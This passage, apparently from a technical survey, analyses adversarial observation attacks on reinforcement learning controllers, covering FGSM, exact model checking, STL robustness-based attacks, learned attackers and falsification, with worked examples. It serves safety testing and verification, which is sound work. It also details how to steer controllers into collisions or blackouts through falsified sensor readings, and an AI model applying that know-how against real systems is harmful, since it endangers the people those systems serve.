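- **Collision avoidance.** An agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. It earns 100 for each step without hitting obstacle 1, and the run ends if it does.
- **Smart grid.** A controller adjusts renewable and non-renewable energy production. A blackout follows if consumption exceeds production, and costs 1,000.
- **Stock market.** A trader starts with some capital and buys, sells or holds stocks. The property is eventual bankruptcy.

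The table gives the change in each property's probability, followed by the running time. "Optimum" is the largest change that any attack on the named feature can achieve, computed from the attacked MDP. The last column shows an FGSM attack that alters all features at once by the same ε.

| Property | Feature | ε | Optimum | Property impact attack | Whole-observation FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
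| *deadlock1* | *done* | 1 | 0.44 (9 s) | 0.19 (20 s) | 0.00 (6 s) |
| *deadlock2* | *done* | 1 | 0.00 (9 s) | 0.00 (20 s) | 0.00 (6 s) |
| *pass_empty*, first row | fuel | 2 | 1.00 (25 s) | 0.25 (20 s) | 0.00 (6 s) |
| *pass_empty*, second row | y position | 2 | 1.00 (27 s) | 1.00 (20 s) | 1.00 (6 s) |
| *station_empty*, first row | x position | 1 | 1.00 (24 s) | 1.00 (6 s) | 1.00 (6 s) |
| *station_empty*, second row | x position | 1 | 1.00 (30 s) | 1.00 (6 s) | 1.00 (6 s) |
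| collision within 100 steps | obstacle 1's x position | 1 | 0.86 (65 s) | 0.46 (213 s) | 0.87 (211 s) |
| blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable production | 1 | 0.95 (2 s) | 0.39 (2 s) | 0.98 (2 s) |
| bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 0.81 (15 s) | 0.08 (20 s) | 0.00 (4 s) |

The first six rows concern the taxi. *Deadlock1* is the endless drive with the second passenger on board, and *deadlock2* is the same drive with no passenger. *Pass_empty* and *station_empty* concern running out of fuel.

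All three methods tie in four rows. The property impact attack does better than whole-observation FGSM in three rows and worse in two. It falls furthest short of the optimum for bankruptcy, where it achieves about a tenth of the possible change.

All three results in the *deadlock2* row are 0, but only the checker's 0 proves that no attack through *done* with ε = 1 can cause this outcome. A property impact of 0 means only that one particular FGSM attack failed, which is why Gross and colleagues call it a weak statement about robustness. Whole-observation FGSM also scores 0 in the first *pass_empty* row, where an attack through fuel alone can make the outcome certain.

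### What whole-observation FGSM does to the taxi

Gross and colleagues explain that their attack does better than FGSM when the victim must still make some correct decisions for the property to come true. The taxi rows support this.

Whole-observation FGSM doesn't depend on the feature listed in the table, so every taxi row with ε = 1 tests the same attack on the same policy. In the *station_empty* rows, this attack makes the taxi run out of fuel before it finishes its first job, with probability 1. The deadlock properties require the taxi to finish a job and never run out of fuel, and *deadlock1* also requires it to pick up another passenger. The attack's impact on these properties therefore has to be 0.

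The two *pass_empty* rows also share one attack, with ε = 2, but its impact is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, so the rows must refer to different properties. Gross and colleagues use the label *pass_empty* for two formulas, F(*empty* ∧ *pass*) and F(*empty* ∧ ¬*pass*), and the results probably follow that order. If so, whole-observation FGSM always makes the taxi run out of fuel without a passenger. The run ends at that point, so the taxi can never run out of fuel with a passenger on board.

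The optimal attack on the fuel reading always makes the taxi run out of fuel with a passenger on board, while the property impact attack does so with probability 0.25. Nothing is random until the first job ends, so before then a fixed attack either always works or never does. The taxi must therefore complete its first job despite the property impact attack, and the outcome then depends on the second passenger.

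The *station_empty* ties are less informative than they look. Gross and colleagues describe the first formula as making the taxi visit the gas station and run out of fuel afterwards. Written with *station* for the taxi being in the station's cell, it is:

((*jobs = 0* U *station*) U (*jobs = 0* ∧ ¬*station*)) U (*empty* ∧ *jobs = 0*)

A U B is true whenever B is true. The part before the last U is therefore true while the taxi is away from the station with no job finished, even if the taxi has never been to the station. As printed, the formula also holds for a taxi that runs out of fuel without ever going there. The formula F(*station* ∧ F(*empty* ∧ *jobs = 0*)) would require a visit to the station. The 1.00 in this row shows that the attacks can make the taxi run out of fuel during its first job, but not that they can control the order of events.

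### Why FGSM falls short on a single feature

The checker and the property impact attack change the same feature by at most the same ε, so the gap between them comes from how they choose the new value. The checker considers every permitted value. FGSM uses the gradient to pick one of the two extremes, so it can't choose a smaller change or deliberately leave the feature unchanged.

The corridor with four cells shows how much this can matter. Its only feature is the cell number, and the optimal attack with ε = 1 reaches the hazard with probability 2/3. FGSM shows 0 or 2 in cell 1, and 1 or 3 in cell 2:

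| Shown in cell 1 | Shown in cell 2 | Probability of reaching the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2/7 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 |

Two signs determine whether FGSM finds the best attack, a weaker one or none. They describe how the network's preference for its usual action changes near the true observation, and are unrelated to where the hazard is.

Whole-number features also make the gradient less reliable. FGSM relies on the network being roughly linear over a short distance, but the smallest possible change here is 1, and the network can behave quite differently after a change that large. Increasing ε can never lower the optimum, but it doesn't necessarily help FGSM, which with ε = 2 always changes the feature by 2 and no longer tries a change of 1. Gross and colleagues found that the impact of some features on *station_empty* differed between ε = 1 and ε = 2.

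FGSM also doesn't account for what happens after the next action. The optimal attack on the selling price raises the probability of bankruptcy by 0.81, compared with 0.08 for the property impact attack and 0 for FGSM on the whole observation. Gross and colleagues don't explain this gap, but a possible reason is that a trader has to keep trading to lose its capital, so an attack that mostly makes it hold its stocks would keep it from going bankrupt.

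A better loss function would solve only part of the problem. According to *Challenges and Countermeasures*, Pattanaik and colleagues proved that FGSM attacks on reinforcement learning don't use an optimal cost function, and proposed one that maximises the probability of the worst action. But they designed it to reduce reward, and some properties require the victim to take good actions first.

The same weakness can affect the choice of feature, because the attack ranks features by the impact FGSM achieves through them rather than by the largest impact possible. If another feature in the stock market had a property impact and an optimum of 0.10, it would rank above the selling price, which has an impact of 0.08 but an optimum of 0.81. The nine tests don't measure this loss because they compare the methods on a feature that is already fixed.

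### When FGSM beats the "optimum"

Whole-observation FGSM has a slightly larger impact than the optimum for collisions (0.87 against 0.86) and blackouts (0.98 against 0.95). It can exceed the optimum because the optimum covers only attacks through one feature. In the collision task, FGSM can alter the positions of the agent and both obstacles at once, while the checker's attacker can alter only the x position of obstacle 1.

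The victim also needs little competence to satisfy these two properties. A confused agent can walk into an obstacle, and a confused controller can cause a blackout, without first completing any other task. In these cases, a crude attack on all features does better than the property impact attack, which achieves 0.46 and 0.39.

Gross and colleagues don't report an optimum for attacks on the whole observation, so the table doesn't show how far whole-observation FGSM falls short of it. The smart grid has five features, so computing that optimum with ε = 1 would take at most 3⁵ = 243 queries per state, compared with three for a single feature. This looks feasible, since the single-feature check took two seconds on this model.

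### Running times

On these environments, the property impact attack isn't reliably faster than the exact computation. It was faster only for *pass_empty* and *station_empty*. The two took equally long for blackouts, and the exact computation was faster for both deadlock properties, collisions and bankruptcy.

For the collision property, the checker took 65 seconds and the property impact attack took 213. This is surprising because the attacked MDP contains every state of the attacked chain, since the FGSM observation is one of those the checker covers. The extra time must come from the work done in each state. The gradient calculation is a likely cause, since whole-observation FGSM took almost as long, at 211 seconds.

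If the listed times are for one feature, ranking all ten taxi features at 20 seconds each takes over three minutes. Running the exact checker on all ten would take about as long and give a better attack. The property impact attack's advantage is its lower memory use.

The exact checker is still available in COOL-MC. In 2026, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* suggested such robustness checks as a further option for the analysis, to find out whether imprecise sensor readings could lead to unsafe treatment decisions.

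### Baselines that don't add up

Gross and colleagues report that, without an attack, the probability is 0.1 for collisions and 0.2 for blackouts. The highest probabilities under attack are 0.87 and 0.97, so the optimal impacts should both be 0.77, but the table gives 0.86 and 0.95.

Baselines of 0.01 and 0.02 would produce exactly the printed impacts. They would also explain how FGSM could raise the probability of a blackout by 0.98. That increase is impossible from a baseline of 0.2, because the result would exceed 1, but from 0.02 it would bring the probability to exactly 1. The version that Gross and colleagues published at ICAART has the same figures. A misplaced decimal point in the baselines is the most likely explanation. In that case, only the baselines are wrong, and no attack on the smart grid can be stronger than whole-observation FGSM.

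### Direction and timing

Property impact is an absolute difference, so it doesn't distinguish between raising a probability and lowering it. Suppose a policy has a violation probability of 0.3. Altering one feature lowers it to 0, and altering another raises it to 0.5. The impacts are 0.3 and 0.2, so an attacker who wants a violation and picks the feature with the higher impact would prevent one instead. The signed difference r_adv − r avoids this. The results table is largely unaffected, because seven of its nine baselines are 0 and can only rise.

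Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) adopted the idea of property impact in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, using a signed difference. They tested it on CyberStrike, their own strategy game, in which the victim controls a blue team of four hackers. The hackers must discover the structure of a red network and break through its defences to a target node. The attacker wants as many red nodes as possible to survive.

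Bissey and colleagues collected 10,000 observations from their trained policies and used FGSM to alter one component of an observation at a single step. If the false observation changed the victim's action, they ran the rest of the game without interference and compared the number of surviving red nodes with the number in the unattacked game. This approach estimates impact by sampling, and it measures a number of nodes rather than evaluating a temporal logic formula. It also leaves out combinations of attacks at several steps, because simulating them would increase the computation exponentially.

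For a victim trained with deep Q-learning, the observation component with the largest average impact showed whether red node R3 defends red node R2. If the attacker hides this connection, the victim may hack R2 while R3 still defends it, and lose a hacker for the rest of the game. Eight of the ten most damaging components, including this one, concerned the structure of the network.

But the effect depended on when the attack happened. Altering the R3–R2 observation in either of the first two steps tended to reduce the number of surviving red nodes, which helped the victim. The largest increases came from attacks at steps 10 and 15. A single figure for each feature doesn't show this difference, even if it has the right sign. The property impact attack applies FGSM in every state, so an attacker who used it here would also alter the observation in the early steps, when that is likely to help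 the victim.

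## How does an attacker use the degree of violation in continuous systems?

The exact attack requires a list of every state the victim can reach, which is impossible for a car or a robot arm. Position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many reachable states and infinitely many false observations in B(s). If the policy outputs a steering angle, Ω(s) can be infinite too. The attack equation still makes sense if an integral replaces the sum, but no program can store v(s) for every state.

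An attacker can instead minimise the robustness value of an STL formula, which measures how close a run comes to violating the formula or how severely it violates it.

### Why a grid is not enough

If we divide the continuous space into cells and treat each cell as a state, two cars at opposite ends of a cell may reach different cells after the same action. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* that each transition then has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and that a different division into cells leads to a different policy.

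Smaller cells narrow the ranges, but the number of cells quickly becomes too large. A car's position, heading and speed are described by four numbers, so dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells.

Time windows further multiply the number of states. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a simulated robot had to visit two regions repeatedly, each within a short time window. The grid had only 16 cells, but the model needed 676 states because progress on the task depended on the last three cells the robot had occupied.

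*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) still lists these problems among the drawbacks of grid-based tools, along with the need to know the system's dynamics and the overly cautious controllers the tools produce. The paper is about designing controllers, but an attacker who steers a victim through false observations faces the same obstacles.

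Without a model checker, the attacker has to try out attacks, and a yes-or-no answer about whether each run violates the property gives little guidance. Suppose one false observation makes a car pass an obstacle at two metres and another makes it pass at five. Neither run violates a one-metre limit, so both get the same answer, although the first is much closer to a violation. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) also object that yes-or-no answers for continuous systems treat a tiny breach of a limit the same as an enormous one.

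### Computing the robustness value

The robustness value comes from *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009). Donzé and Maler compute it with rules that follow the structure of the formula. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness value of φ from time t, f is any function of the state, and ∨ means "or".

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
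|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(sₜ) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | for each t′ between t + a and t + b, take the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, t″) from t up to t′; the value is the largest of these results |

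Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle. If d is the distance in metres, the formula for a five-step trajectory is G[0,4](d − 1 ≥ 0).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| d − 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

"Always" takes the smallest entry in the last row, so the robustness value is −0.3, meaning that the robot violates the limit by 0.3 metres at its closest point. Under "eventually at least 1 metre away", the same run would have the value 2.0, the largest entry.

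Donzé and Maler also state that the size of the value is a guaranteed margin, so the run still violates the limit if each distance changes by less than 0.3 metres. The actual margin can be larger, which is why *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) calls the value an approximate distance. For example, the formula (d ≥ 1) ∨ (d < 1) is true for every d, but its robustness value at d = 1.2 is only 0.2.

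Under "always", the value depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that spends one step at 0.7 metres gets the same −0.3 as one that stays there for the whole run. Donzé and Maler therefore propose a separate measure of how far events could shift in time before the formula switches between true and false.

The rules also compare quantities in different units. If a formula limits both distance and speed, the value is the smaller of, say, a number in metres and a number in kilometres per hour. Switching from metres to centimetres doesn't change the value's sign, but it can change which limit determines the value and therefore which limit the attacker targets.

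A gradient search runs into another difficulty, because the minimum and maximum are not differentiable everywhere. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks*, replace them with smooth approximations when they train controllers. For the minimum of x₁, …, xₙ, the standard approximation is

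−(1/β) ln(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

A larger β makes the smooth version more accurate. For the robot's five steps, β = 10 gives −0.3001, but β = 1 gives −1.10. A low β can also produce the wrong sign. A robot that stays at 1.5 metres for all five steps is safe, with a true value of 0.5, but β = 1 gives −1.11. An attacker can search with the smooth version but should check the result with the exact rules.

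### The white-box Safety Violation Attack

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2024) presents an attack based on this value. The attack targets policies trained to satisfy a formula of the form F φ_g ∧ G φ_c, where φ_g describes a goal to reach and φ_c a safety constraint to respect throughout. In one task, a simulated robot must reach a target area while staying out of three hazard areas.

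In the white-box version, the attacker knows the policy π, the specification and the environment's transition function p, and can alter every sensor reading. (For attackers who know less, Jiang and colleagues train substitutes for the missing parts.) Although they define p as a probability, the attack uses it as a function that returns one next state for each state and action. At each step t, the attacker solves this problem:

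minimise ρ(φ_c) in the next state sₜ₊₁, over all false observations ŝₜ, subject to

- ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖ ≤ ε
- ρ(φ_g) is higher for the reported observation ŝₜ than for the true state sₜ
- aₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- sₜ₊₁ = p(sₜ, aₜ)

The condition on φ_g requires the false reading to make the victim look closer to its goal than it is. If the goal is to come within a certain distance of a target, the attacker must understate the victim's distance to the target. Because the inequality is strict, the attacker cannot show the true state at any step.

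A neural network makes this problem hard to solve directly, so Jiang and colleagues split it in two. The attacker first ignores the policy and looks for the most harmful action:

a* = the action a that minimises ρ(φ_c) in the state p(sₜ, a)

It then looks for a permitted false observation that makes the policy's action as close as possible to a*. FGSM can do this with a loss that refers to a*. Projected gradient descent does the same in several smaller steps and, after each step, moves the observation back into the permitted set if it has left it. The full algorithm is:

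1. Compute the target action a*.
2. Form the permitted set B from the observations within ε of sₜ that also meet the condition on φ_g.
3. Query the policy with the current false observation ŝ.
4. Compute the gradient, with respect to ŝ, of the distance ‖π(ŝ) − a*‖.
5. Replace ŝ with ŝ − η · ε · sign(gradient), where η sets the step size.
6. If the new ŝ lies outside B, replace it with the nearest point in B.
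7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 a fixed number of times, then show ŝ to the victim.

For example, a car might have to stay at least 1 metre from a wall and currently be 1.4 metres away. At each step, if the reported distance is more than 1.2 metres, the controller moves the car forward by half the excess, up to 0.5 metres. Without an attack, the car gradually approaches a distance of 1.2 metres and stays safe.

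The most harmful action is to move forward by 0.5 metres, which would leave the car 0.9 metres from the wall, with a robustness value of −0.1. With ε = 0.4 and no condition on the goal, the attacker can report at most 1.8 metres, so the car moves forward by only 0.3 metres, to 1.1 metres from the wall. If the attacker keeps adding 0.4 metres to the reading, the attack succeeds on the second step, when the car reaches 0.95 metres, even though the car never makes the targeted 0.5 metre move. The car then moves to 0.875 metres and gradually approaches 0.8 metres.

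Splitting the problem can also make the attacker miss an immediate violation. Suppose steering fully left would give a robustness value of −0.5 in the next state, steering fully right −0.4, and driving straight +1. The attacker then targets full left, which has the lowest value. Suppose also that steering ranges from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and that the permitted observations can only produce steering between −0.1 and +1. The closest match to the target is −0.1, so the car drives almost straight and stays safe, although the attacker could have made it steer fully right and violate the constraint.

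Gradient descent may also stop before it finds even the closest action, so a failed search is only weak evidence of safety.

### Real violations and reported ones

Jiang and colleagues call an attack effective if the robustness value of G φ_c is negative for the trajectory of perturbed observations. This is the wrong trajectory, because whether a car is too close to a wall depends on its real position, not the perturbed observation of it.

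In the example above, the car stops about 0.8 metres from the wall while its sensor reports 1.2. The real trajectory violates the limit by about 0.2 metres, but every reported distance is safe, so the attack fails by this definition. Conversely, an attacker could report 0.95 metres for a car that is 1.05 metres away. This attack would count as effective even if the car never came closer than 1 metre.

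The definition probably contains a slip in notation. Earlier in the paper, Jiang and colleagues assume that sensor noise is negligible and use "observation" and "state" interchangeably, but the two differ once an attacker falsifies the observation. Their optimisation problem uses the true next state, and their experiments end a run when the system itself reaches the goal or violates the constraint. The definition should therefore refer to the true states that the victim visits under attack. The condition on φ_g, however, concerns how the victim's progress appears from its sensors.

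If the distance to the hazard is one of the observed features, the reported and real robustness values differ by at most ε. The two definitions can therefore disagree only about runs whose real robustness is between −ε and ε. When ε is small, these runs are near misses and slight violations, where a safety test has to be precise.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* avoids the problem by judging an attack on the safety consequences of the actions the victim carries out.

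### Looking one step ahead

The Safety Violation Attack considers only the next state at each step. The four-cell corridor shows when this is enough. The optimal attack there makes the agent go Right in cells 1 and 2, and the agent reaches the hazard in cell 3 with probability 2/3.

Suppose first that the attacker maximises the probability of reaching the hazard in the next step. In cell 2 this correctly favours Right, but in cell 1 both actions score 0, so the attacker has no reason to send the agent to cell 2. If it breaks the tie by showing the agent its true state, the agent goes Left to the goal and the attack fails. If it tosses a coin each time, the agent reaches the hazard with probability 1/4.

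Now suppose the attacker minimises the expected distance to cell 3 after the next step, counted in cells:

| True cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

Right has the lower expected distance in both cells, so this attacker finds the optimal attack without planning ahead. The robustness value of a formula such as "always at least one cell from the hazard" gives the same ranking, because it only subtracts a constant from each distance.

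The shortcut works in this corridor because cells closer to the hazard have a higher value v(s) under the optimal attack.

Distance can also fail to distinguish between actions. Suppose the policy controls a car's acceleration, and the simulator updates the car's position from its current speed before changing the speed, so every action leads to the same next position. An attacker who minimises the distance at the next step faces the same tie as in cell 1, and has to look two steps ahead or take speed into account.

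### A wall between the agent and the hazard

In the layout below, a wall stands between the agent and the hazard. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it runs into the wall or the edge. The attacker can make it take any of these actions. The numbers are straight-line distances to the hazard.

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | hazard (0) | free (1.00) |
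| Middle row | wall | free (1.41) |
| Bottom row | start (2.00) | free (2.24) |

The agent can reach the hazard in four moves: right, up, up and left. But the first move raises its distance to the hazard from 2.00 to 2.24. An attacker who minimises the distance after the next move instead pushes the agent against the wall, where the distance stays at 2.00. The attacker makes the same choice at every step, so the agent never reaches the hazard, whereas the optimal attack drives it there with certainty.

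Measuring distance along the route would solve the problem here, since the start is four moves from the hazard and the cell to the right of the start is only three. But to compute that distance, the attacker needs a map and has to work backwards from the hazard, which is already a form of planning. In a random environment, the violation probability v(s) is the measure that always ranks the actions correctly.

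Aksaray and colleagues describe the same effect in controller design. A robot with one step left to enter a region should move straight towards it, but with more time, its best first move may take it further away. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the most harmful action at each step is not optimal overall, and suggest using the transition function to compute a sequence of actions instead.

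*STA* (2026), which studies attacks on driving policies, criticises earlier attacks for altering each observation independently and largely ignoring long-term effects. This criticism fits the Safety Violation Attack, but not all step-by-step attacks. The optimal attack on an MDP also chooses one false observation at a time, but it chooses each for its effect on the rest of the run.

### Severe violations or frequent ones

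The attack that "most strongly violates" a specification could be the one with the lowest average robustness value or the one with the highest violation probability, and these can be different attacks. Suppose a car must stay below a speed limit, and its robustness value is the limit minus its highest speed, in kilometres per hour.

| | Violating runs | Other runs | Mean robustness value | Violation probability |
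|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | −10, with probability 0.1 | +1, with probability 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attack B | −0.1, with probability 0.9 | +1, with probability 0.1 | +0.01 | 0.9 |

Attack A has the lower mean robustness, but attack B violates the limit nine times as often. The sign of a robustness value shows whether a single run satisfies the formula. The sign of the mean doesn't show whether most runs do, since attack B has a positive mean even though nine in ten of its runs violate the limit.

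Which attack is worse depends on what the engineer cares about. Exceeding the limit by 0.1 km/h may not matter, while exceeding it by 10 km/h might. If the limit is the point where a machine breaks, attack B is much worse. The violation probability from the attack equation does not measure how severe a violation is.

Very safe runs can distort the mean as well. Suppose one attack reduces the robustness value from 10 to 0.5 in every run, and another leaves it at 10 in nine runs out of ten but lowers it to −0.5 in the tenth. The means are 0.5 and 8.95. An attacker who minimises the mean would choose the first attack, even though it never causes a violation.

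Aksaray and colleagues treat the two aims as separate problems for a controller, which wants to satisfy its formula as often or as strongly as possible. In the task with two regions, they trained one policy for each aim, with 2,000 training episodes per policy:

| Trained to maximise | Mean robustness value | Probability of satisfying the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.084 | 0.732 |
| Robustness value | 0.422 | 0.936 |

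The policy trained for the robustness value did better on both measures. The policy trained to maximise the probability must have fallen short of the optimum, since the other policy achieved a higher probability. Aksaray and colleagues explain that the robustness value gives partial credit to runs that almost satisfy the formula. A learner rewarded only for success searches more or less at random until it first succeeds.

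Jones and colleagues found a larger gap in a similar task after 1,200 episodes. In their test runs, the policy trained for probability never satisfied the formula, while the policy trained for the robustness value always did. An attacker that learns by trial and error could benefit in the same way, because the robustness value shows which failed attacks came close to causing a violation. But if the attacker wants frequent violations, it should make its final choice between attacks by how often each one causes a violation.

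Jones and colleagues also offer a proof that, under certain assumptions, maximising the expected robustness value of an "eventually" formula maximises the probability of satisfying it. The proof varies the probability of success while keeping fixed how strongly the successful runs satisfy the formula. Attacks A and B differ in both respects, so the proof does not cover the choice between them for an attacker who wants a violation "eventually". The result appears to need a further assumption.

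A simple compromise is to limit how far a single run can lower the mean. If every robustness value below −0.1 counts as −0.1, the mean for attack A rises to 0.89 while the mean for attack B stays at 0.01, so an attacker who minimises the mean now chooses B. The search still favours near misses over safer runs, but a severe violation now counts no more than a violation of −0.1.

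## How does an attacker search over a whole run?

An attacker who looks only at the next state gets stuck when the route to a violation first leads away from it, as in the layout with the wall. If the system is too large for the attack equation to be solved exactly, there are two main ways to look further ahead. One is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, as the victim was trained. The other is falsification, which treats the whole run as a function of a sequence of inputs and searches for the sequence with the lowest robustness value.

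### Training the attacker

Against a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms apply to it. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues use a second neural network as the attacker and train it as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a shift Δ.
2. The program adds Δ to s and moves the result into the perturbation set B(s). If no feature may change by more than ε, it simply cuts off any larger change.
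3. The victim acts on this false observation, and the environment returns the next state and the victim's reward r.
4. The program stores the state, the shift, the next state and the attacker's reward, which is −r.
5. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's network to make shifts that led to high total rewards more likely.

The attacker treats the victim as part of the environment, so it doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, or the transition probabilities. It does need to run the victim many times.

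Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running bodies. The table gives the victim's average reward over 50 runs. The strongest earlier attack, their own from 2020, relies on a learned estimate of how good each action is.

| Task | ε | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
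| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |

In the last two tasks, the earlier attack makes the victim fail with a small positive reward, while the learned attacker makes it move in the opposite direction. For both attacks, Zhang and colleagues report the lowest figures they found after trying different training settings, so an attacker trained only once might do worse.

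### Rewarding violations instead of lost reward

Attacking a property only requires changing the reward in step 4. The reward behind the attack equation, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, would work in principle, but the attacker learns nothing from it until a run violates the property by chance.

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, use the robustness value as the reward instead. Their attacker receives 0 until the end of the run, and then the robustness value of the negated specification, computed over the entire run. This value is high when the run badly violates the original specification.

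The robot from the previous section ends its run 1.6 metres from an obstacle, with a robustness value of −0.3 because it came within 0.7 metres earlier. Another robot could end in the same place without ever coming closer, and its value would be 0.6. An MDP can't give two different rewards for the same state, action and next state, so the attacker's state has to include information about the earlier part of the run.

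For an "always" formula, the attacker needs only one extra input: mₜ, the lowest margin so far. Its reward at each step is mₜ₋₁ − mₜ, the amount by which the lowest margin has just fallen.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin d − 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Lowest margin so far, mₜ | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Attacker's reward | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

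The rewards add up to 2.3, which is the initial margin of 2.0 minus the final robustness value of −0.3. The values in between cancel out, so the attack with the highest expected total reward also has the lowest mean final robustness value. An attacker who wants frequent violations rather than severe ones would receive a single reward of 1 when mₜ first drops below zero.

For a formula φ₁ U φ₂ that covers the whole run, where φ₁ and φ₂ are statements about a single state, the attacker has to track two numbers. These are ℓₜ, the lowest robustness value of φ₁ so far, and bₜ = max(bₜ₋₁, min(ρ(φ₂, t), ℓₜ)), the best result so far. The final value of bₜ is the robustness value of the run. Since bₜ can only rise, the attacker receives a penalty of bₜ − bₜ₋₁ whenever it does.

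Many requirements concern the order of events. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff give the example of a traffic rule against overtaking on the right except in congested traffic, which they note is easy to express in temporal logic but difficult to build into a reward function. The automaton from the exact computation also solves this problem for a learned attacker. If the attacker wants the taxi to visit the station and then run empty, its network receives the taxi's state and the automaton state (*waiting* or *visited*), and it earns a reward of 1 when the automaton enters *done*.

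If a formula has a deadline, the attacker needs the number of remaining steps as another input. If a formula repeatedly refers to a short window, such as "visit the station at least once in every five steps", the attacker also needs a record of the last few steps.

### What a learned attacker can't guarantee

Suppose a trained attacker causes a violation in 300 of 1,000 new runs. The optimal violation probability is then at least about 0.3, because the optimum can't be lower than what a permitted attack achieves, but it could be much higher, such as 0.9. If the attacker causes no violations, that is again only weak evidence of safety.

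Q-learning converges to the optimal action values if it stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. Qin and colleagues note that this guarantee may not hold when a deep network replaces the table. They add that the attacker will still eventually find a violating run if one exists, but they give no upper bound on how long this takes.

They also prove a result about reusing a trained attacker from a new starting state. Suppose the attacker violates the specification by a margin τ from one start, every value estimate is within α of the optimum, and the estimates for the old and new starts differ by at most β. The margin from the new start is then at least

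τ − (2α + β)/γᵀ

where T is the length of the run and γ the discount factor. For long runs, γᵀ is tiny. With γ = 0.99 and T = 500 it is about 0.0066, so an error of only 0.001 in the value estimates takes 0.3 off the guaranteed margin. For a deep network, α is usually unknown anyway. In their driving tests, Qin and colleagues found some violating starts with no violating neighbours of similar value, and suggest that training had not come close enough to the optimum.

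### Searching for one bad sequence

Falsification doesn't need a trained attacker. It treats the victim and its environment as a black box that turns an initial state x₀ and an input sequence u into a trajectory y(x₀, u). The search is for

min over x₀ and u of ρ(φ, y(x₀, u))

where φ is the specification and a negative value means a violation.

In the layout with the wall, the agent reaches the hazard by going right, up, up and left. If the attacker can provoke any action at each of four steps, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences. Ranking them by the agent's closest approach to the hazard gives:

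| Closest distance to the hazard | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | 200 |
| 1.41 | 45 |
| 1.00 | 10 |
| 0 (violation) | 1 |

The score now covers the whole run, so a sequence that moves the agent right and then up scores better than one that pushes it against the wall.

Real problems have too many sequences to list, so Wang and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. It samples sequences from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest robustness values, adjusts the distribution to make similar sequences more likely, and repeats.

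Suppose the method starts with equal probabilities for every move at each step, then keeps the 11 best sequences from the table. Eight of them begin with right, six have up second and nine have up third. If each step's new probabilities match these proportions, the chance of sampling the violating sequence rises from 0.4% to about 3%. But only one of the 11 ends with left, so the probability of that last move, which the violation requires, drops from 25% to 9%. A search that narrows its distribution too quickly can therefore never find the violation.

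Longer runs are harder to search, since a 500-step run with one input per step requires choosing 500 numbers. Qin and colleagues note that most falsification methods therefore describe the input signal with a fixed, limited set of parameters. This makes the search manageable but can exclude the worst input sequence.

### Falsifying a braking system

Wang and colleagues applied the method to two learned driving policies, one for braking assistance and one for adaptive cruise control. The victim follows another car along a straight 600-metre lane for up to 20 seconds and must never collide or drive backwards. They write this rule as G(¬*collision* ∧ ¬*reverse*) in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. The search chooses the lead car's starting position, its initial speed and its acceleration during the run.

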